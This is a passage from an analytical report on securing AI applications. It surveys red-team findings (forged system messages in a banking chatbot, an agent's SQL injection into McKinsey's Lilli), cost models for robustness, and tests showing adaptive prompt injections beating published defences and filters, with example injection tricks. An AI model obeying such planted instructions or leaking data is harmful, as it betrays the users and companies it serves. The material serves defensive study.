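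Most of the people and companies describing these incidents also have something to sell or defend. The AI Incident Database's five reports on Cline come from Khan, Cline itself and two security companies, StepSecurity and Socket. Snyk has a partnership with Cline. Aim Security sells protection against attacks like EchoLeak. Its accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves, which matters to a company deciding whether to buy a new product or change a setting. In the questions and answers of *EchoLeak*, Aim Security writes that organisations can stop Copilot from reading external emails. In the full report, Ravia writes that, as far as the team knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack.

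## Findings of red teams that tested whole applications

The thefts at Cline and Nx became public because the intruders published something that other people noticed. A red team, a group with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses, can explain every step it took. Academic experiments on a deployed product usually test one kind of attack, but a red team may use any route its client allows, so its findings show which routes skilled attackers choose.

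### A banking chatbot

In *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, Daniels and Muneer (2026) of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, describe a test of a banking chatbot that was not yet in use. The testers found an exposed API endpoint, an address where a server accepts requests from other programs. They used it to carry out a SQL injection and gain remote control of the database server, and this part of the attack didn't involve the model.

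The second flaw was in the chat history. The chatbot relied on the customer's browser to send the conversation so far with each new message, in an easily edited text format. Each message in such a history normally has a label for its author, and the label "system" marks the developer's instructions. The testers intercepted the history and added false system messages. The model followed them instead of its original instructions and let the testers make unauthorised changes to accounts.

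The cause is a conventional software flaw. Programmers have long known that users can alter anything their browser sends. If an online shop accepts the price from the browser, for example, a customer can change it and buy a phone for a dollar. A reviewer could find the chatbot's flaw without knowing anything about AI. But the edited history only has an effect when the model reads it and acts on it. The false messages also carried the developer's label, which a prompt injection typed into the chat box would lack.

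Daniels and Muneer recommend removing any system message that comes from the browser, and signing the history with a method such as HMAC:

tag = HMAC(k, history)

The server computes the tag with a secret key and sends it to the browser along with the history. When the browser returns both, the server computes the tag again and rejects the history if the two tags differ. A customer who changes even one word can't produce the right tag without the key. The signed text should also identify the customer and the conversation, or an attacker could reuse a genuine history from another chat. Keeping the history on the server would be simpler. Neither fix stops a customer from typing a prompt injection into the next message.

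Daniels and Muneer don't say whether the account records were on the database server that the team controlled. If they were, a thief could have changed them without talking to the chatbot.

### What clients fear and what testers find

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a client whose executives worried about model theft and poisoned training data. The client's application sent its requests to another company's model, so it contained no model to steal and no training data to poison.

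Mandiant's 2025 tests found more ordinary problems. In several applications, the team used SQL injection to extract records, for example from an order system through a chatbot's order-number lookup. In another, changing a user ID let the team save a prompt in someone else's profile. Each time that person logged in, the AI agent emailed their private data to the team.

One chatbot sanitized a malicious script before displaying it in a reply. But when the testers asked for a summary of the application's log, the original script loaded in a browser running on the server, and they gained access to other cloud resources.

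Mandiant also calls prompt injection a "premier attack vector", and in one test it hid instructions in an image displayed at one pixel by one pixel. Its findings support fixing ordinary software but don't suggest that clients can ignore the model.

### Microsoft's hundred products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants). About three quarters of the products were therefore more than a bare model.

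Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. For example, one model that accepts images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team combined several steps:

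1. Prompt injections in less widely used languages revealed the names of the application's internal Python functions.
2. An indirect prompt injection got the model to write a script that used those functions.
3. Running the script sent private user data out of the system.

The team wrote all the injections by hand. This is good evidence that attackers don't need gradients, but weaker evidence that gradients wouldn't help. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to try simple techniques first because real attackers are likely to do so. A team that follows this advice will find mostly simple attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how often each technique failed. They also say that phishing pages collected by Apruzzese and colleagues "successfully evaded" a detector, but the detector had given those pages unclear scores and had not let them through.

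Testers found a way to attack an AI video-processing application without tricking the model. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting video. That version had a server-side request forgery flaw, the same type as the Teams relay in EchoLeak. The testers uploaded a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist of the locations of a video's parts, which an attacker could use to reach internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should also limit the damage from future FFmpeg flaws.

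Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. They expect prompt injection to end up like the buffer overflow, an old memory-handling flaw that layers of protection have largely contained but not eliminated.

### Tests of AI agents

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) covers another year of tests, this time on agents in use. Prompt injection through outside content was the red team's most reliable way in. The testers often used it to plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where a single success could affect many later sessions. Agents also revealed details of their tools and safeguards, often just because the testers asked, and many of the most damaging attacks depended on those details. Safeguards that relied on a person's approval often failed.

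These results cast some doubt on claim (b), that attackers get in mostly through ordinary software, when the target is an agent. An agent that reads strangers' emails gives attackers a way in even if every endpoint requires a login. But Microsoft describes frequencies only in words such as "high" and doesn't give the number of tests, so we can't compare how common the two routes are.

Microsoft added seven types of failure to its list as a result of the year's work. In one, text that an attacker introduces early in a session influences the agent's later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will miss several of these failures, because testers have to follow a complete task through the whole system to find them.

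The red team at the chip company NVIDIA published a similar list in October 2025, after assessing dozens of AI applications. The three main problems it found were programs that run model-written code without enough isolation, document stores with weak permissions, and pages that leak data by displaying links or images from the model. Even without an attack, weak permissions can expose a confidential file to a colleague who asks an innocent question.

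NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of later tests. The agents that the team exploited usually had some of the same four faults: too many people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, they could connect to any outside server, or they had access to unencrypted passwords and keys. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents resisted, or how often those agents had the same faults. The team found agents much harder to test when they ignored unauthorised users. Blocking outside connections slowed the testers down, but they could often still get an agent to reveal credentials in the chat.

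### McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, who use it to search the firm's research and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026 the startup CodeWall tested it with an AI agent that attacks systems on its own. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and gained read and write access to the whole production database within two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI tokens.

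The agent found public documentation for more than 200 API endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of these saved users' searches to the database. A request to it contained field names and values, roughly like this:

`{"search_text": "airline pricing"}`

The code correctly sent the value, "airline pricing", to the database separately from the command. But it pasted the field name, "search_text", into the SQL, so an attacker could put SQL in the name. A prepared statement can't fix this by itself because its placeholders accept only values, not column names. The code has to check each name against a fixed list. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used web application scanner, missed the flaw.

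CodeWall says the data within reach included 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. The agent also read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with a missing permission check. McKinsey (2026) says that it fixed the flaw within hours, and that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

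Both accounts could be largely true. CodeWall counts what an attacker could have read, and says it looked only at what it needed to confirm the flaws. It's possible to count 46.5 million messages in a database without opening them. SmarterX relays a *Financial Times* report in which a source close to McKinsey said that the agent reached only the names of the files, and that the firm stored the files themselves elsewhere. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as the AI security company Promptfoo points out, CodeWall didn't publish the exact requests it used. Price told The Stack, though, that McKinsey had read and amended CodeWall's article before publication.

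The database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that control how it answers. CodeWall found 95 configurations of prompts and models, and says an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single `UPDATE` command. CodeWall read the database but did not change the prompts, so it did not demonstrate that an attacker could alter Lilli's advice, though this is plausible. Its claim that such a change would leave no log trail is less convincing, because a company can set up a database to record changes.

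Promptfoo concludes that AI affected how much damage the attack could do, but not how the attacker got in. By the same reasoning, the shop could give its website read-only access to the assistant's instructions. A SQL injection in the website might then still expose customers' chats, but it couldn't rewrite the assistant's refund policy.

CodeWall's authorisation was also unusual, because McKinsey hadn't hired the company. Price told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws to be permission.

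### Choosing what to test and publish

The client usually decides what a red team may attack. Mandiant writes that it tested applications "based on the needs of clients". If a bank asks for a test of its chatbot but puts the main database off limits, the report won't describe a way into the database, and if the bank asks only for a test of its web server, the report won't include prompt injections. Counts of findings across such reports therefore partly reflect what clients were worried about.

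The publishers also choose which cases to describe, and a test that found nothing is less interesting to readers. Daniels and Muneer end their article by offering Mandiant's services, and CodeWall ends its account by inviting companies to try its product. The flaws are still real, but we can't estimate from a handful of successes what share of AI applications have them.

Larger collections have similar problems. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a 2026 announcement from a company that sells security tests, reports that 32% of its findings in AI applications were high-risk, compared with 12% across all its tests. These are shares of findings, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean more high-risk flaws per application. An AI application with one high-risk flaw among three would score 33%, while an older website with three among 25 would score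 12%. Cobalt's clients had fixed only 38% of the high-risk AI flaws, the lowest rate for any type of application it tests. This low rate is more worrying than the share of high-risk findings, because the clients already knew about the flaws.

As with academic experiments, a red team's success doesn't show that a criminal would choose the same attack. Testers succeed when they find a flaw, whether or not anyone could profit from it. Lilli's flaw would probably have attracted spies or blackmailers, given what consultants discuss, but neither CodeWall nor McKinsey reports that any of them had used it.

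Red-teaming can also give false reassurance. Feffer and Sinha (2024) warn in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A company can truthfully say that a red team tested its assistant even if the team only typed rude questions into the chat box.

### Whether to merge AI and cyber red teams

Cyber red teams existed long before AI red teams, and the two still mostly work separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers reported exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting conventional software.

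The comparison covers only published work, and part of the gap comes from how the two fields are defined, since a paper on AI red-teaming will report attacks on an AI component. Some company teams already test both the model and the software around it. Microsoft's testers scanned for services and exploited an old copy of FFmpeg, and Mandiant's testers used both SQL injection and false system messages against a single chatbot.

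Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Their main argument is that attackers take the easiest route, whether or not it goes through a model. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so two teams that each test half of an application may both miss the problem. Conversely, good controls can make a system secure even if its parts are insecure, and a team that tests only the model can't judge those controls.

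They also argue that AI testers would benefit from adopting established cybersecurity practices. Before a test, a cyber red team and its client agree on rules of engagement, which set out the targets, the kind of attacker to imitate, the legal protection for the testers and how to report flaws. AI testers often lack such agreements. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from a model and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. The US agency CISA takes a similar position in *AI Red Teaming*, which treats AI red teaming as a form of software testing and advises AI evaluators to build on existing methods.

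Opponents reply that AI differs too much from other software. According to Sinha and colleagues, these opponents want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties with their own rules, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who favour testing whole systems, provide some support for this view. Harmful outputs are usually harder to reproduce, explain and rate than conventional flaws. When a prompt produces harmful content, testers may not know how often it will do so again, why it worked or which similar prompts would work too, and they may disagree about whether the content is harmful.

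Sinha and colleagues accept that many AI flaws have no known fix, but point out that cybersecurity has dealt with such flaws before. Spectre, a family of flaws in processors, has no general fix, so engineers block particular attacks and add other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating a type of AI attack like a CWE (a category of weakness) and each specific version of it like a CVE (an individual vulnerability).

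*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a single testing framework that uses different methods for different layers. It uses fixed rules to check servers for known flaws, a language model to examine the code and descriptions of tools, and long conversations to test how an agent behaves. To test the model itself, the framework tries many attacks and measures how often they succeed.

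It seems most sensible for a single team to attack the whole application but use different methods for its parts, because the dispute is partly about who should do the testing and partly about how. Suppose the bank had trained its model to distrust the false system messages, and the attack still worked one time in ten. The chance that ten independent attempts would all fail is 35% (0.9¹⁰), and the team would need 29 attempts to bring the chance of missing the attack below 5%. If the server instead rejected every altered history, the team could read the code that does so and test it with a few altered messages.

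## Cost models for choosing what to defend

A red team can give a company a list of flaws, but the company still has to decide how much to spend on each. For that it needs to estimate what attacks would cost it and how much of that a defence would prevent. Research papers seldom help, because hardly any give the cost of an attack in money. Raff and colleagues, who found few real attacks when they re-examined well-known cases, also worked out when a robust model is worth its price. A robust model is trained to resist altered inputs, which usually makes it less accurate.

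### The largest acceptable loss of accuracy

Take the shop's check on photos of returned phones.

- A is the normal model's accuracy, so it gets a share 1 − A of ordinary photos wrong.
- p is the share of all photos that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy the shop loses by making the model robust.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ the cost of an error caused by an attacker.

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as any other input. The expected cost of errors per photo is then:

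normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The shop breaks even when the two are equal.

1. Subtract cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides: cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)z + cₐp(1 − A + z)
2. Move the last term to the left: cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z
3. Collect the terms with z: cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]
4. Divide: z = cₐpA / [cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp]

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = pA. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of photos, the shop can accept a loss of 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. (The paper's second equation lacks a z after cₙ. Taken literally, with equal costs it would give pA = 1, but the next line has the correct result, so this is probably a misprint.)

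Rare attacks can justify almost the same loss if each successful one is costly. If one photo in 10,000 is an attack, and a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss is 0.0095 / 1.0099, or about 0.94 points. When attacks are rare, the result depends mainly on p multiplied by cₐ/cₙ, and that product is 0.01 in both examples.

Accuracy losses in practice can be much larger. Gmail's file-type model lost more than nine points of accuracy when Google trained it on heavily altered files. If an attack costs the same as an ordinary error, a defense is worth a nine-point loss only when about one file in 11 is an attack. If an attack costs 100 times as much, one attack in 1,000 files is enough to justify that loss.

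Training costs make the robust model harder still to justify. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. If D is the extra training cost per photo and every error costs c, the robust model saves money only when c is greater than D / (pA − z). If z is equal to or greater than pA, it loses money however much an error costs. Suppose the shop spends an extra $90,000, checks a million photos before it next retrains the model, and loses half a percentage point of accuracy. D is then 9 cents, and each error must cost more than $20 for the robust model to save money. With only 100,000 photos, the threshold rises to $200.

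Raff and colleagues write that a robust model helps most when the normal model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, since pA rises with A. Their advice against robust models for most companies rests more on their belief that p is small than on the algebra. They use their own judgement to assign values such as "low" and "large" for each type of attack and attacker.

They suggest measuring p by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions. This works well for common attacks, but rare, costly ones are harder to measure. If one photo in 10,000 is an attack, the shop would have to check about 30,000 photos for a 95% chance of finding even one.

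### Where the assumptions fail

The model is more flexible if s is the share of attacks that fool the normal model and r the share that fool the robust one:

z = cₐp(s − r) / [cₙ(1 − p)]

Raff and colleagues set s to 1, but they cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. If s is 0.33, the acceptable loss in the first example falls from 0.95 points to 0.28.

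Their assumed r is too low for the robust model. The ten robust image classifiers examined in *Auto-ART* (2026) classified 43% to 71% of attacked images correctly. If the shop's robust model were as good as the best of these, r would be 0.29 and the acceptable loss 0.72 points. The two corrections shouldn't be combined, because the 33% applies to attackers who know little about the model and the 29% to attackers who know the model.

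Robust training doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), it also slightly improved a financial model's performance on ordinary data. A company that gets the same result has only the cost of training to weigh.

The biggest omission is the effect of the shop's actions on p, which is held fixed. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) gives an attacker's expected payoff as qV − C, where q is the chance of success, V the value of the target and C the cost of the attack. Attackers proceed only if the payoff is positive. If a false claim for a $600 phone costs $20 to prepare and works 10% of the time, the fraudster makes an average of $40 per claim. If a better model cuts the success rate to 5%, they still make $10 and continue. At 3% they lose $2 per claim and stop, so the shop saves more than a calculation with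 a fixed p would predict.

But the fraudster may switch to a stolen password instead of giving up. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to switch in the other direction too if companies secure only their ordinary software, because attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They therefore argue that model robustness belongs in a company's long-term plans.

### Routes that add

Their model covers a single component, while the shop's assistant has several ways in. The amounts below are invented for illustration.

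| Route | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | 30 | 10% | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Unpatched server | 300 | 1% | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Altered photo that fools the model | 1,000 | 10% | $500 | $50,000 |

If the losses don't overlap, they add up to $200,000. A perfect model would remove only the losses in the last row, so it would save at most $50,000 a year, a quarter of the total. If attackers switched from the photos to stolen passwords and caused another $20,000 of losses, the model would save only $30,000.

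The same reasoning applies to software. Patching the server perfectly would save at most $90,000.

### Steps that multiply

In a combined attack, every step has to work. Suppose, again for illustration, that someone plants a manual with a hidden instruction to approve a refund. The model obeys 10% of the time, the refund tool accepts the improper request in half of those cases, and staff fail to cancel the payment in 40% of the remainder:

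0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02

The attack succeeds 2% of the time. Reducing any of the three numbers to zero stops it, and halving any of them halves the losses. The shop should therefore look for the cheapest reduction, which may not be at the step that fails most often. For example, a programmer might need only an afternoon to make the tool reject every improper refund.

Blocking one step of an attack works only if the attacker can't get around it. EchoLeak identifies two Microsoft services that could relay stolen data, so blocking one would have left the other available.

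Multiplying failure rates can also give a badly wrong answer when the failures are correlated. Suppose a filter misses 10% of prompt injections, and the model follows 10% of all injections. If the two fail independently, 1% get through. But the injections that get past the filter may be unusually well disguised, and if the model follows 60% of those, 6% get through. The correct calculation multiplies the filter's failure rate by the chance that the model fails *given that the filter has failed*, and a company can learn that second number only by testing the two together.

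Language models are likely to share weaknesses, so a filter based on one may miss attacks that also work on the model it protects. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Against Agent*, built an automated attacker that collects prompt-injection strategies as it practises, and found that these strategies also worked on models it had not practised on.

Different types of model can also share weaknesses if they use the same data. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, gave each change a phisher might make to a website a cost, from 1 for changes that could be made within a day to 4 or more for those that take weeks, such as building up traffic. They then found the lowest-cost ways to evade four types of detector. The median cost was 2 for each type, and over 80% of these evasions relied on three easily changed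 features. Making those features harder to fake would help more than adding a second detector that uses them, which would probably do little. The researchers chose the costs themselves, so the median cost is less well established than the finding that most of these evasions rely on a few features.

Correlation between the failures of two checks sometimes helps the defender. If DynaPhish's logo matching and login check had failed independently, 74% of altered pages would have got past both. In fact 67% did, perhaps because one pattern had to defeat both checks.

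### When AI does the attacking

Falling attack costs could change these results by raising p. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 defences against adversarial images, 51 from real research code and 24 simplified versions from a course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images slightly so that the defended model misclassified them. A defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

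The best agent on real code broke 11 of the 51 defences (21%), and the best on the simplified versions broke 18 of the 24 (75%). Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Many failures had little to do with the strength of the defence. The best agent on real code got only 31 of the 51 running in the form it needed, and no agent broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Code that is awkward to run gives little protection against better programmers, and the models in these agents are now nearly two years old. However, the agents had the defence's code, which an outsider attacking a company's private model would not have, and other researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences.

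By 2026, agents were inventing attack methods as well as applying them. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents 33 published algorithms for attacking language models and had them write and test new ones. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the best new algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier one. Most of the new algorithms recombined old ideas, and all of them need full access to the model's internals. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), Fang, Zheng and colleagues had agents turn 30 published jailbreaks into working code in an average of 28 minutes each, so a criminal no longer needs much skill to try what researchers publish.

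Attacks that need little computing can still fail. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared automated prompt-injection attackers on simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Their own attacker needed about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time per attempt, so 529 attempts took about five minutes. With equal amounts of computing, three strong attackers and two versions of their own broke between 43% and 84% of scenarios on the open model Qwen3.6-35B, though one of these rates covers only the easier scenarios. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than 6 of 97 scenarios.

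A single fixed injection had already broken 4 of those 97. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 529 attempts would have broken nearly all of them. But the attempts were strongly correlated, and most scenarios withstood every attempt. Damianakis and Psounis warn that their results don't estimate real-world risk, because their attacker knows the user's task and learns whether each attempt worked. They also didn't test the strongest models.

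*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports another test, in which an automated attacker with a $25 budget never succeeded against leading browser agents, although it had only five tries per combination of task and starting text. Skilled people may do better, since human experts still routinely break language models that automated attacks can't, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

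These results also show that the cost model is incomplete. It assumes that a company builds its own robust model, but the shop could buy a more resistant one. The shop would then pay a higher price per conversation instead of D, and z might be negative if the new model also answers customers better.

#### Cheaper attacks on software

Automation also makes the other routes cheaper. In *Mako* (2026), an AI system exploited conventional web flaws in test applications for about $4.61 each. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed, despite the surge in disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026. Finding a flaw is only part of the work, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cautions that a complete, reliable exploit still costs more than running a model.

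Small companies may be affected most as attacks become cheaper to develop. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $10 per victim needs 5,000 victims to break even. If it costs $500 to develop, it needs only 50 victims, and an assistant that one small shop built for itself becomes worth attacking.

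#### What cheaper attacks do to the break-even point

In the rare but costly case, the shop could accept a loss of 0.94 points. If cheaper attacks make p ten times as large, the acceptable loss rises to 8.6 points, and a robust model that was not worth the money becomes worth it. But the automation that makes attacks cheaper may also defeat the robust model. If the model gets 90% of attacks wrong, the acceptable loss drops back to 1.0 point, and if attackers always succeed, it is zero. Falling attack costs therefore overturn the advice of Raff and colleagues only if the model's defence still works against automated attacks.

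How well limits in the surrounding software work depends less on what each attempt costs the attacker. If a defence lets through 2% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who can afford 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. By contrast, a read-only database account rejects the hundredth `UPDATE` command as it did the first, unless the attacker finds a way around the account.

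## Tests of defences in the model and around it

Testing whether a defence withstands repeated attacks requires attacking it many times and learning from each failure. Developers of defences against prompt injection have often replayed a fixed list of old attacks instead. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences with attacks chosen to suit each one. In the originally reported tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

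### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

The researchers' main automated attack on prompt-injection defences works as a loop:

1. An attacking model writes an injection.
2. The defended assistant processes it, and a critic model comments on the result and gives it a score.
3. A program saves the most promising injections.
4. The attacking model reads some of these, along with the comments, and writes new versions.

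Against other defences, the researchers trained the attacking model itself, rewarding it for text that came closer to working.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text in the prompt to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computed prompt that discourages harmful answers | 96–98% |
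| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text that looks like an injection | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters text that looks like an injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
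| MELON | Runs the assistant twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The tests differed, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. The contrast is clearer with the older tests, in which fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

To train a model against injections, developers show it many prompts with planted instructions and reward it for doing what the user asked. The model can learn to recognise those particular attacks without learning to ignore planted instructions in general. One text that beat the StruQ defence was written as a message from the system's developer, with an instruction to put a "validation token" at the start of the answer.

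Filters are separate models that read the input or output and block anything suspicious. One injection that got past the Protect AI filter looked like an office memo and told the assistant that company policy required it to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to catch this would also block real memos. If a shop receives 5,000 customer messages a day and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 50 messages a day go unanswered.

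MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the documents. If the same tool call appears both times, the user's request can't have been the cause, so a document probably contains an injection. The attackers got around this by adding a line that told any model summarising the text to ignore the injection.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

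These attackers had more feedback than most criminals would. The automated search had access to a filter's confidence score, and the contestants could watch the assistant reason and call tools. Somebody who plants a manual in the shop's document store sees neither. But an attacker could practise on a private copy of any of the four filters except Model Armor, which is proprietary. The researchers tested whether the defences could be broken, and did not try to measure how much work it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that web scans have found are unsophisticated.

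### Resistance figures from the laboratories

Anthropic published unusually detailed figures in the second half of 2026. Some come from a benchmark built by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes, describe the contest behind the benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports results on 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. With 15 attempts, the attacker's chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

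The version used in July was smaller, so its results aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against that model and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, and it notes that it can't tell which extra safeguards the other companies' public services include.

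The benchmark replays a fixed list of attacks, and tests of this kind misled earlier developers. Anthropic therefore also used attackers that had practised. The results for Fable 5.1 vary greatly with the task and the attacker.

| Task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken without injection safeguards | Scenarios broken with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
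| Coding | Stronger version of the same attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Automated | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | Red-teamers' attacks, developed against an older model | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the coding and screen tests, the safeguard was a filter that inspects whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. That matters a good deal if the attacker gets only one attempt, but with 200 attempts the attacker broke 36 scenarios with the filter and 38 without it.

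Anthropic reasonably calls this threat model highly permissive, since the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts unnoticed. However, someone who targets a widely sold coding agent can buy a copy and practise on it unnoticed.

In the browsing test, Anthropic added a classifier that checks each tool call before it runs. The classifier and the filter together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. In a similar test in July, the same combination reduced the number of scenarios in which attacks succeeded against another model, Mythos 5, from 71 of 129 to none. Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, but two checks at different points can still share a weakness. The attacks in the September browsing test came from work against an older model, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do by practising against the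 safeguards.

The tests also revealed a conflict between two safeguards. To stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, Anthropic's products use a classifier that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful injection happened there rather than in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier didn't pass on requests at random. Still, a company that tested only the new model would have badly overestimated the product's resistance to injection.

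Published attack success rates can go out of date within weeks. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of automated attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in coding tasks without the filter. In September the figure was 91%, with the stronger attacker and some requests passed to the older model. The shop should ask which attacker was used to measure a rate and how many attempts that attacker had.

There has still been progress. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, operated a computer through its screen, attackers broke through within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In the equivalent test of Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios, which is much better, although the scenarios may have been different. Filters have improved too. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its old browser safeguards reduced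 the success rate of attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

Google also combines several layers of defence in Workspace, its suite of office software. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google collects attacks from red teams, outside researchers and public reports, and generates variants of them. It retrains its filters on some of the variants and tests them on the rest, with each defence switched on and off. Gavish says that training Gemini this way made it more resistant without making it less efficient at routine work, but gives no success rates. Variants of known attacks are also an easier test than attempts to invent a new kind of attack. In urgent cases, Google can change fixed rules, such as which web addresses an answer may contain, faster than it can retrain a model.

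### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs. Examples are the shop's read-only database account and a refund tool that acts only on the logged-in customer's orders. If the developers have built these limits correctly, an attacker can't get past them by trying repeatedly, but can still misuse the permissions the assistant has.

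Separate credentials limit the damage when an attacker steals one. If the assistant, the website and the email service each have their own password, a thief who gets the assistant's can't use it for the other two. Short-lived credentials also give the thief less time. The drawback is mostly the administrative work of setting up and renewing the credentials.

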